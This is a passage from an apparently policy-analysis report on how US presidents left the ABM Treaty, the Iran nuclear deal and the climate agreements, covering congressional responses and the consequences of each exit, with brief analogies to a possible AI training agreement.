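Congress's best chance to protect the treaty came before Bush gave notice of withdrawal. On 7 September 2001, Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee added a provision to the annual defence bill that required a separate vote before the Pentagon could spend money on any missile defence activity inconsistent with the treaty. They also moved $1.3 billion from missile defence to other programmes. After the September 11 attacks, the committee's chairman, Carl Levin, took the restrictions out. He said that Bush would have vetoed the bill and that it was the wrong time for a divisive debate, according to Boese's *Democrats Say Debate on Missile Defense Not Over*. On 1 October Levin predicted that Bush was "highly unlikely" to leave the treaty soon because he needed Russia's help against terrorism, but Bush gave notice ten weeks later.

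Even critics of the decision doubted they could reverse it. Senator Joe Biden suggested there might be a legal case against withdrawing without Congress, but told reporters it was not "a winning argument" (Schweid, *Bush to quit pact that blocks missile shield tests*). Other senior Democrats warned of a new arms race, while Republicans mostly supported the president (Dannheisser, 2001, *Senior Senate Democrats Criticize Bush ABM Treaty Withdrawal*).

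The notice period gave senators six months to hold hearings or vote, and Democrats narrowly controlled the Senate throughout. But three days before the withdrawal took effect, Senator Russ Feingold complained that there had been no hearing and no significant debate. His resolution, the U.S. Senate's *Disapproving the withdrawal of the United States from the 1972 Treaty* (2002), would have expressed the Senate's opinion that ending any treaty requires its approval. Feingold asked for unanimous consent to pass it, but Senator Orrin Hatch objected, which was enough to block the request (U.S. Senate, 2002). The next day, Dennis Kucinich and other House members filed their unsuccessful lawsuit.

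On 13 June, the day the treaty ended, Jack Reed was the only senator to speak about it on the Senate floor. He called the exit unwarranted because the technologies that would have violated the treaty were still years away (Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*).

The main difficulty in leaving the ABM Treaty was getting a president to decide to do it. The treaty survived for thirty years, including many in which its American opponents were influential, but after Bush decided to leave, nothing in Washington slowed him down. Some supporters of the withdrawal remember it as difficult to achieve. At an event ten years later, recorded in the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, a speaker argued that ratified treaties are extremely difficult to leave, even when they have a supreme-interests clause.

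### Russia's immediate response

Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said with "complete confidence" that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to get through missile defences. In return, he asked that the two countries put their planned cuts in nuclear weapons into legal form.

In January 2002 Russia wanted a formal treaty with strict limits, rules for destroying surplus warheads and its own inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The United States preferred a looser arrangement for sharing data and monitoring reductions. The result was the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, which Bush and Putin signed on 24 May. It limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012.

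Russia therefore got its binding treaty but little of the content it had asked for. The Moscow Treaty did not require either country to destroy the warheads it took out of service, and it set up no inspections of its own. Either side could leave without giving a reason on three months' notice, half the notice the ABM Treaty required. Still, the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, said that the new treaty made it possible to "limit the damage" from the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty (armscontrol.ru's *What was new on STAR Site?*).

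On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The two countries had signed that treaty in 1993, but it never entered into force. It would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry several warheads. When Russia ratified START II in 2000, it made entry into force conditional on US approval of a related package of agreements, which the United States never gave. Russia also warned then that US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for it to leave START II. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia had only a signatory's limited duty, which its Foreign Ministry renounced in the 2002 announcement. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002) reproduces the ministry's statement.

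Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, judged the announcement more symbolic than substantive, because START II was already unlikely to take effect and the Moscow Treaty had overtaken it. But the Moscow Treaty did not ban multiple warheads, so Russia could now keep old multiple-warhead missiles such as the SS-18 instead of paying for many new single-warhead ones. President George H. W. Bush had called such weapons the most destabilising in 1992, but President George W. Bush's spokesman said that the president was "not terribly concerned".

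Russian leaders had practical reasons for staying calm. Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov described the American defences as "virtual" and saw no need to retaliate against something that did not exist. Putin also wanted better relations with Washington. Some Russian politicians were much angrier. Bellona (2002), an environmental group that follows Russian nuclear issues, reported that the Duma's speaker thought the United States had lost the trust of other countries.

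### Did the costs come late?

The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote that the exit would not cause an arms race with Russia. For several years he seemed right. Both countries kept reducing their deployed warheads, and in 2010 they signed New START, which set lower limits and included inspections. But they still disagreed about missile defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* explains that New START's preamble recognised a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and that Russia threatened to leave that treaty too if American defences grew.

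In March 2018 Putin presented new strategic weapons and called them a response to the ABM exit and the defences the United States had built since. The weapons included the Sarmat heavy missile, the Avangard hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. According to the transcript in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, he complained that Washington had rejected every Russian offer to cooperate on missile defence, and told it to listen now.

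Russia has continued with these weapons. On 21 October 2025 it flew the Burevestnik cruise missile for 14,000 kilometres over 15 hours, and a week later Putin announced a test of the Poseidon underwater drone (Liang and Karamitsu, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*, 2025). An earlier Burevestnik exploded in 2019, killing five scientists. In May 2026 Putin said both weapons were in the "final stages" of development, according to OPB's *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026).

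James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls leaving the ABM Treaty an "epic mistake" and argues that it gained the United States very little security (*The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2021). By 2021 the US national missile defence system had 44 interceptors and had succeeded in 11 of 19 tests. None of those tests used a target as fast as a North Korean missile aimed at the continental United States. In Acton's view, these defences were too weak to stop North Korea, but they led Russia and China to build new weapons because both feared what later versions might do.

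Acton also argues, less convincingly, that the treaty would have allowed about as good a defence, with up to 100 interceptors in North Dakota. Article I forbade a defence of the national territory, which would have been hard to reconcile with a North Dakota site meant to protect the whole country from North Korea. The United States might have had to negotiate an amendment, which Russia could have refused.

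*Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, disputes the view that American defences were the root cause of Russia's build-up. Washington aimed its system at smaller states, offered joint exercises and transparency, and agreed in New START not to convert missile launchers to hold interceptors. Putin had said in 2001 that US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was no threat. The analysis also argues that Burevestnik does not alter the nuclear balance, because Russia could already strike the United States with ordinary missiles.

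Putin's two statements are easier to reconcile than this suggests. In 2001 the United States had no working national defence and Russia wanted good relations, so he had good reason to sound unworried. By 2018 the United States had interceptors in Alaska and California. Acton points out that Russia first tested its glider in about 2004, two years after the US exit, and sees this as support for a link between the two. But a weapon that new rarely goes from decision to flight test in two years, and Soviet engineers had worked on gliders in the 1980s, while the treaty was in force. Some of the work probably began before Bush gave notice, which counts against Putin's story.

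Leaving the ABM Treaty most likely made Russia's weapons programmes easier to justify and perhaps larger, though it was not the only reason for them. It also removed the one agreed limit on the growth of American missile defences, so Russian planners had to prepare for systems that might never be built. Consequences of this kind take more than a decade to appear, and by then neither Bush nor the Congress of 2002 had to answer for them.

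### Why the Iran deal was a political commitment

Iran signed up to the nuclear deal, formally called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium, which makes fuel for reactors and, if taken much further, material for bombs. In return, the others lifted sanctions.

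The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. For fifteen years, the Iran nuclear deal capped the country's enrichment at 3.67 percent and its stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium compound (about 203 kilograms of uranium). Iran also shipped most of its stockpile to Russia, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and accepted much closer inspection.

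No government signed the deal. That July, Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that the administration was not submitting it to the Senate because "you can't pass a treaty anymore." Republicans controlled the Senate and nearly all of them opposed the deal, so it could not have won a two-thirds vote. Not making the deal a treaty also appealed to Washington because the United States could restore sanctions quickly if Iran cheated, without having to show that a treaty allowed it.

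On 20 July 2015, the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Mulligan notes that some observers believed the resolution made at least parts of the deal binding under international law. The administration disagreed, and the dispute had little effect on what a later president could do at home.

### The senators' letter and the review act

On 9 March 2015, while negotiators were still working on the nuclear deal, 47 of the 54 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. Tom Cotton, a first-term senator from Arkansas, organised it. The senators wrote that an agreement without Congress's approval would be a "mere executive agreement" that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They pointed out that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while many of them would stay for years.

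Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the senators' letter as propaganda and replied that such a revocation would plainly violate international law. He would have been right if the deal had been a binding executive agreement, but two days after the letter, Kerry told senators that the administration was not negotiating a legally binding plan. So the senators had, if anything, overstated the deal's legal force. The next president withdrew from it three years later, as they had warned he could.

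Congress then gave itself a formal part in the process. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 400 to 25, and Obama signed it on 22 May 2015. It applied to any nuclear agreement with Iran, whether or not the agreement was legally binding. It worked in three steps:

- The president had to send Congress the full text within five days of reaching an agreement.
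- Congress then had 30 days to review it, or 60 if the text arrived during the summer, and the president could not lift sanctions imposed by statute in the meantime.
- Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval that would keep those sanctions in place, but the president could veto it.

Obama would have needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but under the review act his opponents needed two thirds of both houses to override a veto. On 10 September 2015, 58 senators voted to move to a final vote on disapproval, two short of the 60 needed, so Obama never had a resolution to veto. The next day the House rejected a resolution approving the deal, but that vote had no legal effect. The review period ended, and sanctions were lifted in January 2016.

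The deal thus took effect although most members of Congress had opposed it. The review act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that lifting sanctions was justified. If he declined, Congress could use a fast procedure to restore sanctions. Trump certified twice and then refused in October 2017, saying the benefits to Iran were out of proportion to what it had given up. Congress had 60 days to use the fast procedure but did not. The act contained no similar procedure for preserving the deal if a president wanted to leave.

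### The exit of May 2018

Little could stop Trump from leaving the Iran nuclear deal, because it was a political commitment, which a president can drop alone. Four days before the withdrawal, Mulligan found that American law allowed several ways to impose new sanctions, even if using them would break international law. The president could use some of them alone.

Many sanctions on Iran were still law, and the deal depended on the president signing waivers every few months to keep them from applying. Trump could bring them back by no longer signing, without having to revoke anything.

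On 8 May 2018, Trump announced that the United States would stop taking part in the Iran nuclear deal and ordered the sanctions restored. He objected that its limits on Iran's nuclear program would expire, that it ignored Iran's missiles and support for armed groups abroad, and that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. A week earlier, Israel had displayed Iranian records of that work, which its agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse.

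Trump withdrew without a finding by the inspectors that Iran was breaking the deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had reported regularly since January 2016 that Iran was keeping within the main limits, apart from two small, brief excesses of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. On 9 May, the day after Trump announced the withdrawal, the agency's director general confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Critics of the deal could fairly answer that inspectors can confirm only what they can see. The agency later found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, though these came mostly from much earlier activity.

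The United States reimposed sanctions in two stages, on 7 August and 5 November 2018, to give companies time to wind down their business. Foreign firms that traded with Iran risked losing access to American customers and banks. European governments stayed in the deal and passed rules to protect their companies, but most large firms left Iran anyway. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to well under a million by the middle of 2019.

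Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a binding treaty, the 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. On 3 October 2018 the court ordered the United States to ensure that its sanctions did not block food, medicine and aircraft safety parts. The same day, the administration gave a year's notice that it would end the treaty. The Senate had consented to the treaty, but Trump did not consult it about leaving.

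### What Iran did next

Iran kept to the limits for a year while it waited for Europe to make up for the lost trade. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would begin to exceed them. It said the deal allowed this, citing two paragraphs under which it could stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if the others brought back sanctions.

The figures below come from the IAEA's quarterly reports and count kilograms of uranium.

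| Date | Highest enrichment | Total enriched stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Limits under the deal | 3.67% | About 203 kg |
| May 2018 | 3.67% | About 124 kg |
| November 2020 | 4.5% | About 2,443 kg |
| February 2021 | 20% | About 2,968 kg |
| June 2025 | 60% | About 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at 60% |

Most of the effort in enriching uranium goes into the early stages, so going from 60 percent to weapons-grade, about 90 percent, takes relatively little more work. By the IAEA's measure, 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

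The US exit began this sequence, but the steepest increases also had other triggers. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent in December 2020, days after the assassination of the country's leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, which Iran blamed on Israel. The government went to 60 percent in April 2021, after sabotage at its main enrichment plant and while President Joe Biden was offering to return to the deal. Iran's leaders could have stopped at 4.5 percent but chose to go higher partly to improve their bargaining position.

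### The demand for guarantees

Talks on restoring the Iran nuclear deal opened in Vienna in April 2021. Iran wanted an assurance that no later president would leave again, and Biden's officials replied that he had no legal power to bind his successors. In October 2021 Biden said in a joint statement with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany that the United States would return to the deal and stay in compliance as long as Iran did. That commitment covered at most the rest of his presidency.

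In February 2022, Foreign Minister Hossein Amir-Abdollahian told the Financial Times that Iranians could not accept a head of state's word as a guarantee after the US withdrawal from the deal. He suggested that Congress, or at least its leaders, might make a political statement supporting the deal. A few days earlier, 33 Republican senators had written to Biden promising to obstruct any agreement that he did not submit to Congress.

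Iran wanted a promise that the United States would never leave the deal, and a Senate vote would not have provided one. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty overwhelmingly, and a president still withdrew from it. Iranian negotiators turned to practical protections instead. They asked to keep advanced centrifuges in sealed storage, so that Iran could restart them quickly, and they asked for foreign companies to have time to complete contracts if Washington left again.

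The negotiators came close to agreeing on a text in August 2022, but the talks then stalled, partly over guarantees. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close its investigation of the uranium traces, and Washington refused to take the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, off its list of terrorist organisations. That autumn, Iran's violent suppression of protests and its supply of drones to Russia made an agreement politically much harder for Biden.

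### UN sanctions and war

Resolution 2231 had an unusual enforcement mechanism called snapback. Any participant in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

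The United States had helped design the snapback mechanism but, in practice, could no longer use it after leaving the deal. When the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, it argued that the resolution still listed the country as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members of the Security Council objected, including Britain and France, and the attempt failed. The sanctions returned only after three US allies, Britain, France and Germany, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism expired. They took effect a month later, but Iran, Russia and China refused to accept them as valid.

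Trump opened new talks with Iran in April 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 22 June, American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. Iran then restricted inspections, and the agency could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The American and Iranian governments signed the Islamabad memorandum that June, but a later president could leave it as easily as Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal.

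The US withdrawal in May 2018 did not lead directly to the war. Israel had opposed Iran's nuclear programme long before the deal, the regional conflict that followed Hamas's attack in October 2023 brought the two countries into direct combat, and Iran decided for itself how far to enrich. But the deal's caps on enrichment and stockpiles would have run until about 2031. If both sides had kept to the deal, Iran would not have had 441 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium in June 2025.

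### How much did legal form matter?

The ABM Treaty ended 182 days after Bush announced the US withdrawal, and the last American sanctions on Iran returned 181 days after Trump's announcement. The United States was still bound by the ABM Treaty during those months, so its missile defence programme had to stay within the treaty's limits until June 2002. In Iran's case, the United States had already left the deal, and the delay was a courtesy to companies that Trump could have shortened. Many firms began to pull out of Iran at once.

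The ABM Treaty also required Bush to state his reasons for withdrawing, which the Iran deal did not require of Trump. This did little to constrain Bush, since he could decide for himself whether his reasons were good enough. Congress could have tried to make either withdrawal harder by statute but did not. Its law on the Iran deal gave members a way to reject the deal and later to end it, but no way to protect it.

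The agreements' legal form seems to explain little about how the other side responded. Russia could wait because it had a large arsenal and the United States had not yet built the defences that the treaty restricted. Iran lost billions of dollars in trade within months, and it could enrich more uranium almost as soon as it decided to. If the United States left an AI agreement, a rival that had only paused its largest training runs would be closer to Iran's position, since it could restart them quickly.

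Russia and Iran had both prepared for a US exit. Russia tied START II to the ABM Treaty two years before the US withdrawal, and Iran negotiated paragraphs into the nuclear deal that covered the return of sanctions. After the United States left, each dropped the commitments it had made conditional on US compliance, then asked for a firmer agreement. Bush could offer Russia the Moscow Treaty because it faced almost no opposition in the Senate, which approved it unanimously in 2003. Biden had no such support for a deal with Iran, whatever its legal form.

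## What do the climate exits show about leaving and rejoining?

The ABM Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal never came back into force after the United States left them, but the United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice and rejoined it once. It is also leaving the 1992 UN climate convention, the treaty on which Paris is based, and will be out on 27 February 2027. Presidents took all these steps without a vote in Congress. No other country has followed the United States out, but US promises on climate now seem to last only while the president who made them is in office.

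### How the Paris Agreement avoided the Senate

American negotiators had good reason to avoid a climate agreement that needed the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements on Climate Change* (2010), President George H. W. Bush's officials told senators considering the UN convention in 1992 that any later protocol with binding emissions targets would come back for their consent. In 1997, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. Biniaz explains in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that senators objected to binding limits on developed countries without limits on developing countries in the same period. No president asked the Senate to approve Kyoto.

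By 2015 Republicans controlled the Senate. Werksman, in the Maryland Journal of International Law, describes how the Obama administration sought an agreement that the executive branch could join alone. The negotiators made the procedures binding but not the targets. Each party has to prepare a national climate plan, submit it and update it every five years, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. Rich countries also have to help poorer ones pay for climate action, which continues duties they already had under the 1992 convention. In its first plan, the United States promised to cut emissions 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025.

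The final draft of Article 4.4 nearly upset this arrangement because it said that developed countries "shall" take the lead by setting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" increase their efforts. The Obama administration believed that "shall" would make the cuts legally binding and require the deal to go before the Senate, according to E&E News' *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis*. Some countries wanted to keep the word, but after talks on the conference floor, the organisers changed it to "should". That change made "all the constitutional difference", according to the law blog Balkinization (2015).

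The Paris Agreement is a treaty under international law, but some of its provisions create no legal obligation (Bodansky 2016). Politicians often describe it less precisely as non-binding, as President Trump did in 2017.

The Obama administration never publicly explained which legal authority it used to join the Paris Agreement. Mulligan lists the possible sources as the 1992 climate convention, existing statutes such as the Clean Air Act, the president's own constitutional powers, or some combination, and finds no limit on withdrawal in any of them. Koh would have wanted Congress involved in an exit, but few others disputed that Trump could leave an agreement Obama had joined alone. The only real obstacle was the agreement's own withdrawal clause.

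### Article 28 works once

Article 28, the withdrawal clause, combines a three-year bar on giving notice with a one-year notice period.

| Step | Announced | Formal document received | Took effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit from Paris | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | 3 years 5 months |
| Return to Paris | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 | 30 days |
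| Second exit from Paris | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 1 year 1 week |
| Exit from the UN climate convention | 7 January 2026 | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | 1 year 7 weeks |

The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before the election that first made Trump president. When he announced the US withdrawal in June 2017, he had to wait more than two years before he could give notice. That August his ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, wrote that the United States would give notice "as soon as it is eligible", in a letter reproduced in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2017). Secretary of State Mike Pompeo sent the notice on 4 November 2019, the first day the agreement allowed (United Nations, 2019). The exit took effect one day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost.

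President Biden reversed the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, with a single sentence accepting "every article and clause" of the agreement (White House, *Acceptance on Behalf of the United States of America*, 2021). New members wait thirty days, so the agreement took effect again for the United States on 19 February 2021, after the country had been out for 107 days (UN Climate Change, *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement*, 2021).

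The Paris Agreement's three-year bar delayed the first US withdrawal partly because Trump chose not to go around it. Under Article 28, a country that leaves the 1992 convention also leaves Paris, and the convention's three-year bar had expired in 1997. Mulligan notes that some commentators recommended this route. If Trump had given notice to leave the convention in June 2017, the United States would have left both agreements by the middle of 2018.

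The three-year bar did not delay the second exit. Article 28 counts the three years from when the agreement entered into force "for a Party", so the American return in February 2021 probably started a new period. That period would have ended in February 2024, eleven months before Trump returned to office. He ordered the exit on his first day, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records that notice was given a week later.

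A three-year bar on withdrawal is shorter than a four-year presidential term, so whether it restrains the next president depends on when the previous one joined. Obama joined in his last months in office, and nearly the whole bar fell in Trump's first term. Biden joined on his first day, so the bar expired while he was still president and did not restrain his successor. A president who rejoined early in 2029 would have the same problem. The one-year notice period applies every time, but a president who gives notice in the first week of a term can still keep the country out of the agreement for almost three years of it.

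Even the long delay before the first exit took effect preserved American membership more than American policy. Trump said in June 2017 that the United States was ceasing all implementation, more than three years before it stopped being a party. He went further in his order *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (Federal Register, 2025), which declared that the country would treat its withdrawal "and any attendant obligations" as effective immediately on giving notice.

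Under international law, the Paris Agreement bound the United States until January 2026. Knox, Bodansky and Rajamani (2025), in *The Trump Administration Steps Back from International Environmental Cooperation*, thought the country was unlikely to breach the agreement before then. The only two obligations due before the exit were to submit a climate plan and a progress report, and Biden's officials had already submitted both. A notice period preserves only what an agreement requires during that period. Paris required very little, whereas the ABM Treaty's six-month notice period kept real limits on missile tests in place.

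### Leaving the 1992 convention

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering the government to leave 66 international organisations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says the organisations no longer served American interests. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, but also the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the UN's staff college.

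A country cannot formally resign from many of these bodies, some of which, such as the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are offices of the UN. The memorandum therefore defined withdrawal from UN entities as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them, as far as the law permits. This definition made sense for a staff college but caused confusion about the climate convention, which has parties and a withdrawal clause. For seven weeks it was unclear whether Trump intended to leave the treaty formally or only to stop participating in it or funding it.

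The formal notice came on 27 February 2026. Under the convention's one-year rule, the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The United States is therefore still a party in December 2026 and could cancel the notice. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that no other country had announced it would leave the convention.

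Unlike Paris, the convention is an Article II treaty. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, by former lead US climate negotiator Sue Biniaz and University of Pennsylvania law professor Jean Galbraith, says the Senate approved it in October 1992 by a voice vote with no opposition. (Some reports give the result as 92 to 0, but a voice vote produces no count.) The unanimous approval did not visibly make it harder for Trump to leave. The Senate had attached no condition about withdrawal in 1992, Congress had passed no law against leaving, and neither house voted on the decision.

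The United States stopped taking part before its exit took effect. In 2025 it missed key meetings and failed to submit the greenhouse gas inventory that the convention requires. Biniaz and Galbraith concluded that its behaviour might be hard to tell apart inside and outside the convention. The convention's terms allowed the withdrawal, but failing to submit the inventory breached them.

A country that leaves the climate treaties still has some legal duties. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that customary international law obliges all states to prevent serious harm to the climate and to cooperate. Knox and colleagues explain that, in the court's view, a country that is outside the treaties and does not cooperate bears the full burden of proving it meets those duties. The opinion is not binding and would be hard to enforce against the United States.

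The list of 66 was not final, because the memorandum left Trump's wider review open. On 28 September 2026 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000, according to an Associated Press story relayed by Ifeng, a Chinese news site. The Council of Europe also drew up the AI convention that the United States has signed but not ratified.

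### Could a later president rejoin without the Senate?

International law makes a return simple. A country becomes a party to the climate convention 90 days after it deposits its consent, and it can join Paris 30 days after that. If a new president sent the first document on 20 January 2029, the United States could be back in the convention on 20 April and in Paris on 20 May. Because Paris is open only to members of the convention, the second exit from Paris will be slower to reverse than the first. Reversing it also raises the question of whether the Senate's 1992 vote still counts under American law, which Biden did not face in 2021.

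*Rejoining Treaties* (Galbraith 2020) is the main study of the problem, written before anyone had left the convention. One safe option is to ask the Senate for a second two-thirds vote, but that vote could easily fail. Between 2001 and 2010, the Senate approved only one treaty that any senator was recorded as voting against. A president could instead rejoin by executive agreement, with or without an act of Congress, though officials and senators might object to treating a former Article II treaty this way. Galbraith prefers a third option, in which the president rejoins on the basis of the Senate's original vote.

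She has three arguments for it. First, the Senate often attaches detailed conditions to its consent, but it typically does not say that the consent ends if the country leaves. Second, presidents often ratify treaties years after the Senate has approved them, and in 2003 George W. Bush took the country back into UNESCO, which Reagan had left, apparently under the old statute authorising membership. Third, if withdrawal cancelled the Senate's consent, a single president could undo a decision that took two thirds of the Senate.

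The argument from practice is the weakest. Late ratifications show that the Senate's consent does not expire if unused, but not that a president can use it twice. The UNESCO case involved a statute, which remains law until Congress repeals it. Galbraith accepts that no past case is directly on point.

Nobody seems to have argued at similar length that rejoining requires a new Senate vote. Galbraith found a 1986 student article that said rejoining the World Court's general jurisdiction would need the Senate's consent, but it gave no reasons. The best argument is probably that the Senate consented to one ratification, and President Bush used that consent in 1992. Almost none of the senators who gave it will still be in office in 2029, and they voted before either Kyoto or Paris existed. Galbraith also concedes that reusing old votes adds to presidential power and lets presidents "zig-zag" in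 and out of treaties. But she replies that the law would be tilted against international agreements if presidents could leave them without the Senate but could not rejoin them without it.

The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, argued in January 2026 that the withdrawal itself needed the Senate's approval. Its energy justice director, Jean Su, warned that letting the withdrawal stand "could shut the U.S. out of climate diplomacy forever" (quoted in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*). Her warning would hold only if rejoining required a new two-thirds Senate vote, which Galbraith disputes.

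Michael Gerrard, a climate law specialist at Columbia University, says in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026) that no court has decided whether a withdrawal cancels the Senate's consent, and that judges might again refuse to rule. If they refused, the president's decision to rejoin would stand, just as the decision to leave has. A president who relied on the 1992 vote would therefore probably succeed, whether or not Galbraith's theory is right, because the UN would accept the document rejoining the treaty and anyone who objected would have as much trouble getting into court as the people who have challenged withdrawals.

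Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, support Galbraith's reading but accept that a new statute could cancel the 1992 consent. Congress would therefore have a fairly simple way to make the exit last, provided the president signed the bill.

The theory also depends on the treaty partners. A large convention open to all countries has to let a former member back in under its ordinary rules. A treaty between two countries ends when one of them leaves, and no American legal argument can revive it unless the other country agrees. Russia did not have to restore the ABM Treaty after the United States withdrew, and China would not have to restore a bilateral treaty on AI.

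### What the other countries did

After the United States gave its first notice of withdrawal in 2019, China and France jointly called the Paris Agreement "irreversible", the European Commission said its door remained open, and Israel's environment minister said his country would not follow the American example. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2020) records these reactions and counts 187 parties at the time. When the second exit took effect in January 2026, the United States was still the only country ever to have left, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. No other departure has been reported since.

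The others have also kept meeting. In June 2026 China, the EU and Canada hosted a climate conference in Brussels, where China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that the absence of some countries would not slow the process (InfoQuest, a Thai news agency). Biniaz and Galbraith suspected that many governments were relieved that the Trump administration was absent. That is plausible, since the administration had been pressing other countries to do less. In August 2025, for example, four cabinet members threatened to retaliate against governments that supported a global charge on emissions from ships.

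The climate exits suggest that an agreement can survive an American withdrawal, but Paris is an easy test. Each member sets its own target and can lower its ambitions without leaving, so membership is a poor measure of effort. A UN report in October 2026 found that the world was heading for more warming than experts had projected a year earlier and named the United States as a big reason, according to AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). But Sadasivam (2025), in *2025*, describes other countries, led by China, rapidly building renewable energy during the same period. Many of them have economic reasons to do so whatever Washington decides.

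### What is left of the commitment

Knox and colleagues think that reversing position with every change of administration undermines confidence in the United States as a negotiating partner. Nevitt and Patel call the pattern "climate whiplash" and blame Congress, which could have made rules on leaving or rejoining but has not. Neither article measures the loss of confidence.

A climate target covers many years. The Obama administration set its 2025 target in 2016, and by 2025 Trump had disowned it, Biden had replaced it with a more ambitious one, and Trump had disowned that too. Although every withdrawal and return followed the agreement's rules, other governments could not reasonably have treated either target as a forecast of American emissions. They could rely on a target only for as long as they expected the party that set it to hold the White House.

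Rejoining also does not restore everything lost by leaving. Biden needed one sentence to make the United States a party again, and a president in 2029 might need only two short documents. But since 2025 the Trump administration has closed the State Department's climate negotiations office, cancelled a $4 billion pledge to the UN-backed Green Climate Fund and repealed the official finding that allowed the government to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. A new president would have to hire negotiators, find the money and write new rules, which opponents could challenge in court. Even then, poorer countries that planned projects around American money will have lost years.

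How much a temporary withdrawal matters depends on what the agreement controls. The 107 days that the United States spent outside Paris in 2020 and 2021 made almost no difference to the climate, because warming depends on emissions over decades. Under an agreement that limited the training of powerful AI models, an absence of that length could matter a great deal, because rejoining would not undo what a rival had learned from a model trained in the meantime.

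## Can Congress forbid a president to withdraw, as it did for NATO?

Congress passed no law to stop presidents from leaving the ABM Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal or the climate agreements. It acted in advance for two other treaties. In 2019 it ordered a 120-day wait before the government could start leaving the Open Skies Treaty, and President Trump ignored the order. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without legislators' approval, and no president has yet defied that ban. Congress would probably have the better argument in a court case over the NATO ban. But a court might never rule on it, and a president can keep the country in an alliance while contributing very little to it.

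### The Open Skies law

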